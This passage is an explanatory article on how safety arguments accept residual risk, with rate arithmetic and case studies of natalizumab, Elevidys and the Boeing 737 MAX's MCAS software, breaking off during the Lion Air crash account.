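# Severe harms from AI systems that fall within accepted residual risk

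## Accepted risk in a safety argument

A safety argument is the reasoning, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies and regulators rely on such arguments for chemical plants, medicines, aircraft and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. In almost every such argument, they accept that the system will sometimes hurt people, and in many they state how often. When a death or another severe harm occurs, somebody has to decide whether it is one of the harms that people accepted when they approved the system or evidence that the argument is wrong. If it is an accepted harm, the system usually stays in use and the harm is added to a count. If the argument is wrong, the maker may have to change, restrict or withdraw the system.

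A safety case is a document that sets out a safety argument. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, defines it as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment" (quoted in Wagner and Carlan, 2024, *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build one from three parts. Claims are statements that are true or false, evidence consists of facts such as test results, and arguments are the reasons the evidence supports the claims.

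### What a safety argument claims

Suppose the maker of an infusion pump, which feeds a painkiller into a patient's vein at a set speed, claims that the pump is safe enough for adult patients on staffed hospital wards. Three smaller claims support that one: the motor never runs faster than the speed on the screen, nurses notice the alarm, and a built-in limit blocks the most dangerous doses. The maker has tested the motor on a bench and the alarm in trials with nurses.

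The alarm and the ceiling are risk controls, measures meant to prevent a harm or make it less severe. A nurse can still type 8 instead of 3, both of which are under the ceiling, and the patient then breathes too slowly for some minutes until staff step in. The maker estimates from the trials and the record of older pumps that this will happen once in every 10,000 uses. The hospital's safety board records this estimate and approves the pump.

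The maker could get the figure to zero only by keeping the pump off the market. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors in *ALARP "at a glance"* that nobody can entirely eliminate the risk of an activity without stopping it, so some harm will occur even where the controls are as good as the law demands. HSE calls this "an uncomfortable thought for many people".

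The top claim in a safety case is usually modest. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives engineers a template in which the top claim is that the system is "sufficiently safe" throughout its operational life. The template also calls for a separate argument that the chosen definition of "sufficiently safe" is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues do not supply the definition, and they consider it extremely hard to settle because it depends on how people perceive the risk, what benefits they would trade for it and what ethical questions the system raises.

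The reasoning is also open to later correction. Wagner and Carlan note that safety arguments are usually inductive, so true premises give some support for the conclusion but do not guarantee it. A coherent argument can still rest on a premise that turns out to be false once the system is in use.

### How people come to accept a residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all planned safety measures are in place. *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard for medical equipment makers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it in nearly the same way and treats risk as a combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The pump's residual risk includes slow breathing in 1 of every 10,000 uses. That figure is an accepted failure rate, meaning a frequency of a named harm or error that was written down beforehand and judged tolerable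 by someone entitled to judge it. Harms that match it are called expected harms because their kind, severity and frequency were written down before they happened, but calling them expected does not excuse anyone.

One way to decide whether a risk is acceptable is to set a fixed numerical limit. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, HSE's 2001 account of how it makes decisions as a regulator, sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The upper limit for tolerable risk is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers, and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who bear a risk "in the wider interest of society". These upper limits protect each individual however much others benefit. HSE regards a risk below one in a million per year as broadly acceptable for both groups. It treats the numbers as guidelines and says they "rarely bite", because most British industries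 do far better. In construction, for example, the annual rate of fatal accidents was 1 in 21,438 in 1999/2000. In 2025 HSE was reviewing its guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the framework's principles (HSE, 2025).

A different test applies between the two lines. The duty-holder, meaning the firm or person responsible, must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test goes back to *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment that weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it. The duty-holder can reject a measure only by showing that these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In HSE's examples, spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly not. Unlike ordinary cost-benefit analysis,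 the test can require a firm to adopt a measure that costs more than its benefit is worth.

The third route, familiar in medicine, weighs the residual risk against the benefits of using the system. ISO requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk and to specify in the risk management plan how they will judge the overall residual risk, but it prescribes no acceptable level. The European Union's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires that the residual risk of high-risk systems "is judged to be acceptable" and that providers test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", but the article gives no figures. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the provision as a version of ALARP. He points out that the Act also covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy,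 for which it gives no numerical threshold either.

How a risk was accepted matters once a harm occurs, because each kind of acceptance can fail differently. Deaths can exceed a numerical limit. An ALARP judgement can fail even if there are no more deaths than expected, if an accident reveals a cheap safeguard that the firm overlooked. A judgement about benefits can become outdated when a safer alternative comes on the market.

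### How bad it was, and what it shows

An incident's severity is separate from what it shows about the claims in the safety argument, though people easily confuse the two. A typing error that leaves a patient short of breath for ten minutes harms that patient, but it gives almost no new information about the pump, because the board had already allowed for such errors. If the motor runs at twice the set speed and a nurse at the bedside stops it at once, nobody is hurt, but the claim about the motor is false, and every pump of that model may have the same fault.

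Wagner and Carlan turn this difference into a monitoring method for driverless cars. They attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to the individual claims of a safety case to detect when a claim might be false. Some indicators count deaths, crashes and near hits. Others count events that may come long before any harm, such as sensor malfunctions or failures to perceive an object. When the data contradict a claim, the operator should respond, if necessary by grounding the whole fleet while it diagnoses the problem.

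A severe harm sometimes also changes policy without anyone revising the estimate of the risk. In 1993 four young people died while canoeing at Lyme Bay in England. According to the consultation paper that followed, the historic risk of death in such activities was low, and formal licensing normally covered work such as making explosives or running nuclear installations. Licensing rules for providers of adventure activities still came into force in April 1996. HSE attributes them to public concern, saying that society expects a very high standard of care from organisations that offer such activities to the young.

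Severity should determine, among other things, how fast to investigate an incident and what the victims are owed. Reopening the safety argument means re-examining its claims and assumptions, rather than only repairing the fault or compensating the victims. Whether to reopen it depends mainly on what the incident shows about those claims and assumptions.

### Six questions about a harm

The following six questions are a way to present cases from very different industries in the same order. Several have counterparts in the standards, but no regulator or standards body has issued the six as a test.

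1. Is the harm of the kind that the safety argument documented?
2. Is it no more severe than the documented harm?
3. Does the number of such harms fit the documented rate?
4. Did the harm come from the assumed cause?
5. Did it happen to the people for whom the argument was made?
6. Did someone entitled to accept the risk do so before the harm occurred?

An electric burn from the pump would be a different kind of harm from slow breathing. A death from slow breathing would be the same kind of harm, but more severe. Because risk combines probability with severity, accepting brief breathing trouble in 1 of 10,000 uses does not cover deaths at that frequency. But if the board had written only "patient harm, 1 in 10,000", burns, overdoses and deaths would all have counted as expected. A drug label is less likely to be read this broadly because it lists side effects by name.

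The cause of a harm needs to be examined separately from its rate, because a harm can fit the accepted rate and still expose a missing safeguard. Between 1994/5 and 1998/9, the average annual risk of death from gas in Great Britain, through fire, explosion or carbon monoxide, was 1 in 1,510,000. This was below the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) threshold of one in a million. Some incidents happened because landlords had skipped simple safety checks on gas heating, and HSE responded with firm enforcement where appropriate, despite the low average. The average was low partly because most people had their appliances checked, so a death in an unchecked flat shows that this safeguard had failed there.

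Unintended use makes it harder to settle which people a safety argument must cover. If a ward uses the pump on a child, the maker can reply that the argument covered only adults, but that reply is weak if the use was easy to foresee. ISO requires manufacturers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines in terms of readily predictable human behaviour. The template by Hawkins and colleagues includes a separate claim that the system stays sufficiently safe outside its defined operating context. The AI Act, in the European Commission text, requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to adversely affect people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. So if a foreseeable user outside the stated population is harmed, the argument is probably defective, because it should have dealt with that user.

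The last question guards against setting the accepted level of risk after the harm has occurred. The US military's system-safety standard, in the extract on AcqNotes' *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"* page, requires the appropriate authority to accept a known risk before people are exposed to it. Under 2015 Defense Department policy, the rank of that authority rose with the risk. A programme manager could accept low and medium risks, while high risks went to the department's senior acquisition executives. In Britain, Parliament discussed reports on the danger from a cluster of industrial installations near homes on Canvey Island, on the Thames, and ministers judged the danger just tolerable after improvements. An estimate in a company's own files has much less authority than such a decision, especially if the people at risk never learned of it.

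If the answer to any of the six questions is "no", the earlier acceptance did not cover this harm, and somebody has to judge it afresh. This does not prove that the system is unsafe. If all six answers are "yes", the safety argument normally still holds. The exception is an argument that relies on ALARP, because even a fully expected harm may reveal a cheap safeguard that the firm should have had.

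### Checking the rate

The question about the rate is partly a matter of arithmetic. The check needs a count of harms and a figure for exposure, the amount of use in which harm could have occurred. If every use carries the same small chance of harm, and one harm does not make another more likely, then the number of harms follows the Poisson distribution. The probability of exactly *k* harms is

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k / k!

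where λ (lambda) is the expected number of harms, e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to k (with 0! equal to 1). To find λ, multiply the accepted rate by the exposure. The pump's rate of 1 in 10,000, over 50,000 uses, gives λ = 5.

Five is an average, and the actual count will scatter around it. Adding up the formula for the relevant values of k gives these probabilities, on the assumption that the accepted rate is correct:

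| Harms observed in 50,000 uses | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.03 |
| 12 | 0.005 |

Five or more harms are therefore slightly more likely than not, and eight should cause little concern. Twelve would be rare if the true rate were 1 in 10,000, so the board should suspect that the rate is higher. The mathematics does not determine how many harms should prompt suspicion, so it is best to set that threshold beforehand, taking into account how many products are being monitored. If a regulator monitors twenty such pumps, all exactly as safe as their makers claim, there is still a 48% chance that at least one will cause ten or more harms.

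Severe harms are often so rare that the expected number is far below one. Suppose the pump has been used only 1,000 times, so that λ = 0.1, and one harm has occurred. If the safety argument is true, the probability of at least one harm by this point is 0.095. The harm is unusual, but on its own it is a poor reason to call the argument false, since about one new pump in ten would cause a harm this early.

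A better measure of how much the event should change anyone's estimate of the rate is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. If the true rate is ten times the accepted one, then λ = 1 and the probability of exactly one harm is 0.368. At the accepted rate, it is 0.090. The single harm therefore favours the tenfold rate by about 4 to 1. No other constant rate makes exactly one harm more probable. At a hundred times the accepted rate, about ten harms would be expected by now, so a single harm is strong evidence against that rate.

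How far the 4 to 1 ratio should shift someone's estimate depends on the evidence they had before the incident. Someone who had thorough tests and gave the tenfold rate a 1% chance should now give it about 4%, while someone who had thin evidence and gave it 20% should now give it about 50%. A second harm in the same 1,000 uses would raise the ratio to about 41 to 1. A single harm can also be stronger evidence against a stronger original claim. If the argument predicted only a thousandth of a harm, one harm favours a thousandfold higher rate by nearly 370 to 1.

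### What a matching count leaves open

The board expected five harms in 50,000 uses, and five occurred, but this is weak evidence that the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 in 31,000 to 1 in 4,300. If the pump caused harm at twice the rate the maker claimed, there would still be a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer harms.

A short record without harm is even weaker evidence. A pump that causes harm at ten times the accepted rate still has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 uses without harm. It takes about 30,000 uses without harm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Wagner and Carlan describe the same problem for driverless cars. All the indicators may be satisfactory at launch, but confidence in them is low and grows only as the fleet drives farther. This makes it hard for a company to compare its crash rate with that of human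 drivers in the early years.

The total can also match the expected number when one of the maker's claims is false. If two typing errors and three motor faults cause five harms, the board sees the total it expected and may miss the false claim. Harms also do not always occur independently and at a steady rate. A faulty batch or a bad software update can cause a cluster, and the Poisson figures do not apply to clusters. AI products are especially exposed to this because many run on a model that another company maintains. Lee and colleagues warn that such models can change outside the system owner's control. After such a change, uses of last month's version may be weak evidence about this month's.

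Under-reporting is a worse problem. If staff report only one breathing incident in five, 25 real incidents produce five reports, and the pump passes the check at five times its accepted rate. The board can correct for this by multiplying the expected number of harms by the share that people report, but that share is often unknown and seldom stable. A much-publicised death can prompt many reports of older incidents, so the count can rise even though the pump hasn't changed. Some reports will also concern patients whose breathing would have slowed without the pump. To allow for them, the board needs the base rate, which is how often the harm occurs in a comparable population without the system.

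The exposure figure may be no more reliable, because manufacturers know how many pumps they have sold but may have only a rough idea how often hospitals use them. If the 50,000 uses were really 5,000, the expected number of harms falls to 0.5, and the chance of five or more drops from more than 1 in 2 to about 1 in 5,800. The figure must also count only uses in which the harm was possible. If only patients with weak lungs can be harmed, and they account for one use in twenty, then only 2,500 of the 50,000 uses count, and the risk to those patients is twenty times the average. Without a usable exposure figure, five reports are compatible with almost any rate, so the decision has to rest on the other questions, especially what caused the harm and who was harmed.

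## Drug harms named on the label

In US drug regulation, how fast a company must report a harm depends on the first two of the six questions, which ask about the kind of harm and its severity. A company that tests or sells a drug must alert the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to every reaction that is serious and unexpected. Serious reactions include those that cause death, put life in immediate danger, or lead to a hospital stay, lasting disability or a birth defect. A reaction is unexpected if it is missing from the document that describes the drug's known risks. That document is the label for a drug on sale or, for a drug in clinical trials, the investigator brochure that the company gives to the doctors running the trials.

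The comparison with the label is strict. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats a reaction as unexpected if it is more severe or more specific than those on the label. Hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue, is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis or raised liver enzymes. A stroke from a clot that travelled to the brain is unexpected if the label lists only strokes in general. A harm that pharmacologists could have foreseen is also unexpected if the label does not include it. *IND safety reporting*, the section on drugs in trials, likewise treats a reaction as unexpected if the brochure mentions it only for other drugs of the same class and not for the drug being tested.

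The company normally has 15 calendar days to file a report, or 7 if an unexpected reaction in a trial kills a patient or puts the patient at immediate risk of death. In trials the company also needs some evidence that the drug caused the event, and how much it needs depends on how common the event is without the drug. One case of Stevens-Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction, can be enough, because the condition is uncommon and drugs are a well-known cause. If patients in the trial would often have the event anyway, the company has to show that it is more frequent among those who took the drug than in a control group. Once a drug is on sale, reports from doctors and patients count whether or not anyone blames the drug. Filing a report is not an admission by the company that the drug caused the harm.

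Serious reactions that the label already lists reach FDA more slowly, in periodic reports that the company submits every quarter for the first three years after approval and then once a year. Each report contains an individual record of every such case, a narrative summary and analysis, and a history of what the company has done about adverse reactions, such as changing the label or starting a study. The regulation does not explicitly require the analysis to cover frequency.

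During trials, a company has 15 days to report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious reaction over the rate in the brochure. FDA once required fast reports of increased frequency for drugs on sale too, but revoked that requirement in June 1997 (Federal Register, 1997). If a labelled reaction starts killing twice as many patients, the reporting rule therefore allows the company to wait for its next periodic report, which may be almost a year away. European rules for medical devices do require "trend reporting" of significant rises in expected harms.

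Whether a reaction is "expected" affects only how quickly FDA learns of the case. The test doesn't consider what caused the reaction or whether the patient belonged to a group the company had studied. Two medicines show how much those omissions can matter. Both are biological products, so once on sale they fall under a separate section of the code, according to FDA's page on mandatory reporting by manufacturers.

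### An infection that nobody had seen in the trials

Natalizumab, which Biogen Idec sells as Tysabri, is an antibody for multiple sclerosis (MS), a disease in which the immune system attacks the brain and spinal cord. Patients receive it by infusion every four weeks. It binds to a protein on white blood cells and keeps them from entering the brain. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, published in March 2005, reports that natalizumab reduced relapses by 66% compared with a placebo in one trial. In another, patients who added it to Avonex, an older MS drug, had 54% fewer relapses than patients on Avonex alone. FDA granted accelerated approval, a route for drugs against serious diseases, in November 2004 after about one year of data from these trials, and required the company to continue them for a second year.

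About 1,100 MS patients had taken the drug for a year or more by then, and none had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). PML is a brain infection, caused by the JC virus, that often kills and leaves many survivors severely disabled. Most people carry the virus from childhood, but it almost never causes disease unless something has weakened the immune system, as AIDS or an organ transplant can. FDA had looked hard for signs that natalizumab weakened the immune system this way and found none.

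The absence of PML cases among 1,100 patients was weaker evidence of safety than it may have seemed. If the drug caused PML in 1 of every 1,000 patients, there would be a 33% chance of seeing no cases in a group that size. That result ruled out, with 95% confidence, only risks above about 1 in 370. This calculation assumes that a patient's risk does not grow with longer treatment, which later turned out to be false.

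On 18 February 2005 Biogen gave FDA preliminary information about two cases of PML, one of them fatal. Both patients had MS and had been in a long-term trial for more than two years, according to a presentation by Jones and Katz of FDA's neurology division, *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*. Within days Biogen suspended sales and stopped dosing in its trials, and FDA made the trial halt legally binding. The agency left the drug's approval in place, but no new patient could get it. A third case was soon found in a patient who had died after taking natalizumab for Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

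Two cases were enough to suspect natalizumab because the base rate was close to zero. PML was not known to occur in MS patients, and neither patient had any of the usual risk factors. Even if 1 in 100,000 MS patients would develop PML without the drug, which is a generous assumption, the expected number of cases among the about 3,000 people who had taken it in trials would be 0.03, and the chance of two or more would be about 1 in 2,300. FDA was more cautious in public, calling the link unproven, partly because both patients had also been taking Avonex. It justified the suspension by the possibility that other patients had undetected early infections.

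FDA also told worried patients that it knew of only two confirmed cases among more than 8,000 people who had received the drug, or 1 in 4,000. But some 5,000 of those people had taken at most a few doses since the approval. Both cases were among the roughly 1,100 trial patients who had taken natalizumab for over two years, a rate of about 1 in 550. Counting thousands of people who had barely started treatment made the risk look about seven times smaller.

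### The 2006 review and the second approval

Judging whether the risk was acceptable required knowing how many cases there were. In *Evaluation of patients treated with natalizumab for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, Yousry, Major and colleagues (2006) tried to find every case in the clinical trials. They invited 3,417 people who had recently taken the drug for MS, Crohn's disease or rheumatoid arthritis, and 3,116 (91%) came for evaluation. These patients had received an average of 17.9 monthly doses. The researchers took their histories, examined them, scanned their brains and tested some patients' spinal fluid for the virus's DNA.

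An expert panel reviewed the files of 44 patients who had suspicious symptoms, abnormal scans or a lot of virus in their blood. It ruled out PML in 43 but could not decide about one MS patient, whose disease was getting worse but who lacked the necessary tests. The only confirmed cases were the three already known, which gave a risk of 1.0 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 2.8).

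The drug's manufacturers paid for the scans and clinical procedures, but the US National Institutes of Health news release *Evaluation of Patients Treated With Natalizumab Finds No New Cases* (2006) describes the panel as independent, with a government virologist in the chair. The panel searched thoroughly enough that it is unlikely to have missed many cases. Because there were so few cases, the true risk could still have been anywhere between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 360. The review also could not show what would happen to patients after three or four years of treatment.

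Before an advisory meeting in March 2006, FDA staff wrote that the risk from natalizumab was not well quantified and that "it is unclear for which patients the risk-benefit profile would be acceptable", Psychiatric Times reported. The 12 outside advisers voted unanimously to bring the drug back, although 5 opposed its use as a first treatment. FDA agreed in June 2006 and acknowledged that there would be further deaths, according to FDAnews (2006).

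When FDA approved natalizumab a second time, the label carried a new boxed warning about PML, the most prominent kind of warning on a US drug label. The label generally reserved the drug for patients whom other MS drugs had failed or harmed, and they were to take it without other drugs that alter the immune system. The June 2006 edition of FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* describes PML as an infection that "usually causes death or severe disability" and adds that no one could predict who would get it.

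FDA and Biogen also set up a restricted programme called TOUCH. FDA's *TYSABRI® Risk Minimization Action Plan* limits the drug to registered doctors, pharmacies, infusion centres and patients. Each patient signs a form confirming that they understand the risk. Staff go through a checklist of symptoms before every infusion, and if an answer is worrying, they withhold the infusion until the prescribing doctor specifically permits it. If a centre fails to return the checklist, Biogen normally sends no more of the drug for that patient. The doctor examines the patient after three months, after six months and every six months after that, and must also renew the authorisation every six months.

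PML was now a labelled reaction, so under the ordinary rule Biogen could have left new cases for its periodic reports. FDA instead required Biogen to report every confirmed case within 15 days, along with any other serious opportunistic infection and any death, whatever the cause. Biogen also had to send FDA regular analyses of the PML rate. The plan does not set a rate at which sales would stop again.

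In February 2005, a case of PML contradicted the safety argument because nobody had documented such a harm. After June 2006, a similar case in a patient who fitted the label was an expected harm, though the infection was no less severe. FDA had named the infection and its severity, its advisers had debated the rate in public, and the patient had consented in writing. The approval survived later cases because the people responsible had changed what they claimed about the drug, who could take it, and how closely doctors watched for symptoms.

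### What the average concealed

In 2009 Biogen's head of drug safety put the risk at about 1.2 per 10,000 patients, Practical Neurology reported, which was roughly an eighth of the review's estimate. The number of cases then rose much faster than the number of patients. Practical Neurology's *Update on Risk of PML Infection Associated with Tysabri* (2024) cites TOUCH figures for the United States showing 0.27 cases per 1,000 people treated by 2009 and 2.25 by 2015.

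The drug had probably not become more dangerous. PML is most likely after two years of treatment, and in 2009 many patients had not yet been treated that long. A rate per patient counts someone who has had one infusion the same as someone who has had fifty. The early figure was accurate as a count but a poor guide to the risk for a patient who planned to stay on the drug.

Bloomgren and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, had enough cases to look for differences between patients. They used reports from medical practice, clinical studies and a Swedish registry. Biogen and its partner Elan funded the work. By the end of February 2012, there were 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 patients, or 2.1 per 1,000. The researchers divided the patients by three risk factors: antibodies to the JC virus in the blood, a sign of past infection;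 more than two years of treatment; and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system.

Stored blood from before the diagnosis was available for 54 of the patients who developed PML, and all 54 had the antibodies. About 55% of MS patients in general had them, according to Practical Neurology (2012). If the antibodies had no connection with PML, the chance of all 54 testing positive would be less than 1 in 100 trillion. Bloomgren and colleagues estimated the risk of PML at 0.09 per 1,000 or less for patients without antibodies. For patients with all three risk factors, it was 11.1 per 1,000 (confidence interval 8.3 to 14.5), more than a hundred times as high.

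FDA had already put similar estimates on the label in January 2012, on the day it cleared a blood test for the antibodies. The table shows the risk for patients who test positive (FDA, 2012).

| Length of treatment | Cases per 1,000, no earlier immunosuppressant | Cases per 1,000, earlier immunosuppressant |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | under 1 | 2 |
| 25–48 months | 4 | 11 |

An average conceals such differences because it weights each group's risk by the group's size:

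R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here R is the average risk, w is each group's share of all patients and r is the risk in that group. Patients can be split into just two groups, the 45% without antibodies and the 55% with them. The first group's risk is at most 0.09 per 1,000, so it contributes about 0.04 to the average of 2.1. The second group's risk must therefore be nearly 4 per 1,000. A doctor who quoted the average would have greatly overstated the risk for nearly half of her patients and understated it for the rest.

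The average rate of 2.1 per 1,000 also misleads anyone who checks whether the number of harms fits the accepted rate. Suppose a clinic has treated 1,000 patients, all without antibodies, and has seen two cases of PML. This looks normal against the average. At the correct rate for these patients, however, the chance of two or more cases is about 1 in 260, and the clinic should ask whether its blood tests are faulty. According to the label, a second clinic with 1,000 patients in the highest-risk group should expect eleven cases. Judged by the average, that number would look like a disaster, because the chance of eleven or more cases would be about 1 in 77,000.

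The overall rate had also doubled. At 1.0 per 1,000 there should have been about 100 cases by early 2012, and 212 is far too many to put down to chance. The 2006 argument was therefore wrong about the rate, at least if its estimate is read as applying to treatment of any length. FDA reopened the argument, revised its numbers, changed the label several times, and warned doctors and the public, but it kept the drug approved and on sale. Jones and Katz, who spoke before the antibody test was available, described the agency's position as "no regulatory action indicated at this time".

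That was a defensible choice, because the new findings let doctors reduce the risk in a way they could not in 2006. A patient without antibodies could continue with much less worry. FDA advised careful thought about continuing treatment in patients who had antibodies and at least one other risk factor, but did not forbid it. Some patients with severe MS might still reasonably accept a risk of 1 in 90 if other drugs had failed them, but they would now know the risk was that high instead of believing it was 1 in 1,000.

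Risk turned out to vary within the groups in the 2012 table. Laboratories can measure how strongly a patient's blood reacts in the antibody test and express the result as an index. In a 2016 document on minimising the risk of PML, the European Medicines Agency used this index to refine the estimates. HALMED, Croatia's medicines agency, reproduces the full table in *PML risk estimates per 1,000 patients in anti-JC virus antibody positive patients*. For patients with antibodies who are in their sixth year of treatment and have never taken an immunosuppressant, the estimated risk is 6 per 1,000 without an index value, 0.6 per 1,000 with an index of 0.9 or less, and 10 per 1,000 with an index above 1.5.

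Patients can also move from one group to another. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) describes a study in which 10.9% of patients who began without antibodies acquired them during treatment, and it reports a recommendation to repeat the test about every six months. The result can depend on which test is used. In a study of 39 patients who switched to a near-copy of natalizumab, the share with a positive result rose from 13% to 52% when a different company's test replaced Biogen's, possibly because the tests differed and not because the patients had changed. If a treatment's safety depends on sorting patients correctly, somebody has to check the sorting method too.

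The number of infections these measures have prevented is hard to estimate. After rising steeply, the US rate stayed between 2.1 and 2.2 per 1,000 from 2016 to 2023. Researchers at Biogen and the software firm Cytel credit better selection of patients, which is plausible. But they calculated the rate by dividing all cases so far by all patients so far, so an influx of new patients can hold it down for a time. There was also no comparison group without TOUCH. Jones and Katz ended their account of the programme with the question "Does it really help?" The programme is most justifiable as a way of collecting evidence, because its nearly complete follow-up of patients helped researchers find that longer treatment and previous use of immunosuppressants raise the risk.

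Natalizumab now faces a more serious challenge from competing drugs. Glenn and colleagues put the worldwide PML rate at 3.43 per 1,000 in February 2024, from Biogen's data. They also note that ocrelizumab, a newer MS drug, has shown similar benefits, while the PML risk with natalizumab is "orders of magnitude higher" than with drugs of ocrelizumab's type. In 2006 FDA accepted the risk because many patients had no good alternative. That reason has weakened, even though no recent case of PML has revealed anything new about the drug. Natalizumab is now easiest to justify for patients without antibodies, for whom the difference in risk is much smaller.

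### Elevidys and a more severe form of a labelled injury

Elevidys is a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that mainly affects boys. The disease destroys their muscles, puts most of them in wheelchairs by their teens and shortens their lives by decades. The therapy, made by Sarepta Therapeutics, uses a modified virus to deliver a gene for a shortened version of the muscle protein that patients lack. Patients can receive it only once, and doctors cannot remove it afterward. The FDA approved Elevidys in 2023 for children aged four and five who could walk, and extended the approval in 2024 to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

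The label already had a warning about acute serious liver injury and instructions to monitor the liver after treatment. In March 2025 Sarepta announced that a 16-year-old had died of acute liver failure, and in June it announced a second such death. Neither patient could walk. After the first death, Sarepta said that liver injury was a known side effect but acknowledged that no earlier case had been so severe.

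That concession matters more than the warning because a label that lists liver injury does not cover fatal liver failure, just as one that lists hepatitis does not cover hepatic necrosis. The first death was therefore already more severe than the harm on the label, and there was no accepted rate of fatal liver failure to compare it with. More than 800 people had received Elevidys by then, but even if none of them had developed liver failure, that would have ruled out only a risk above roughly 1 in 270.

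After the second death, Sarepta stopped supplying Elevidys for patients who could not walk and began planning to add sirolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system, to their treatment. In July another patient's death became public. He had received an experimental Sarepta gene therapy for limb-girdle muscular dystrophy, which used the same type of virus as Elevidys. On 18 July FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta at first refused to stop supplying patients who could walk, saying its data showed no new or changed danger for them. Three days later it agreed to a temporary pause.

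On 28 July FDA recommended that Sarepta end the pause for patients who could walk, after finding that the death of a boy in Brazil was unrelated to the therapy. In November 2025 the agency approved a new label with a boxed warning about acute liver injury and liver failure. The label now covered only patients aged four and over who could walk, and Sarepta had to carry out a further safety study.

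The regulator thus split the patients into two groups after two deaths. This was thinner evidence than doctors had for natalizumab, which they had used for years before they could divide patients by all three risk factors. If one patient in five had been unable to walk and everyone's risk had been equal, both deaths would have fallen in that group by chance 4% of the time. A real difference was plausible because doctors set the dose by body weight, so older, heavier patients receive more of the virus. But two deaths cannot establish that patients who can walk are safe. The ability to walk may be only a rough proxy for whatever determines the risk, and a heavy boy who still walks may have more in common with the patients who died than with a four-year-old.

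Families who wanted access to continue had a strong argument. Duchenne destroys muscle that does not grow back, so a child who waits a year for better safety data may lose abilities that no later treatment can restore. Many parents felt they understood the danger and should be free to choose. Sarepta also stressed that patients were losing muscle while shipments were on hold. The argument's weakness is the evidence of benefit. In the main placebo-controlled trial, Elevidys did not produce a statistically significant improvement on the primary measure of movement after a year, although some secondary results were better. A family can reasonably accept a small risk of death for a treatment that preserves walking, but that risk is harder to weigh when the size of the benefit is in dispute.

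By July 2026, when Sarepta appointed a new chief executive, sales of Elevidys were declining despite the new label, and competitors were emerging (Fidler, 2026, *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*).

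## The Boeing 737 MAX and a crash risk accepted for a time

After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) kept the model in service while Boeing prepared a fix, whereas Biogen had suspended natalizumab within days of learning of two infections. FAA staff calculated that without the fix the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes. The agency relied on pilots to prevent another crash until the fix was ready, but a second MAX crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

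### One sensor and an assumption about pilots

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. A sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the measured angle was too steep, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS was conventional automation, not machine learning. It applied fixed rules written by engineers to whatever reading the sensor gave.

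The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor wrongly showed a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight and could do so again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing's safety argument relied on pilots to deal with such a fault. A Boeing official later told the American Airlines pilots' union that the MCAS "function and trained pilot are part of the system", according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. To a pilot, the fault would look like a runaway stabiliser, an emergency that 737 crews already trained for. FAA guidance assumes that pilots recognise and react to one within four seconds. Boeing rated an MCAS malfunction as a "major" hazard. *Flawed Assumptions Pave Path to Disaster* (2019), a post on the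 engineering blog Satcom Guru, points out that the next rating up, "hazardous", would have required a design that could survive the failure of one sensor.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. In 2012, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing noted the event in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but it has found no record of telling the FAA. During flight testing, it also made MCAS more powerful without redoing its analysis of a sensor failure. It judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one.

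### The emergency directive and the risk calculation

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, and all 189 people on board died. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, a day earlier, but that crew had recovered.

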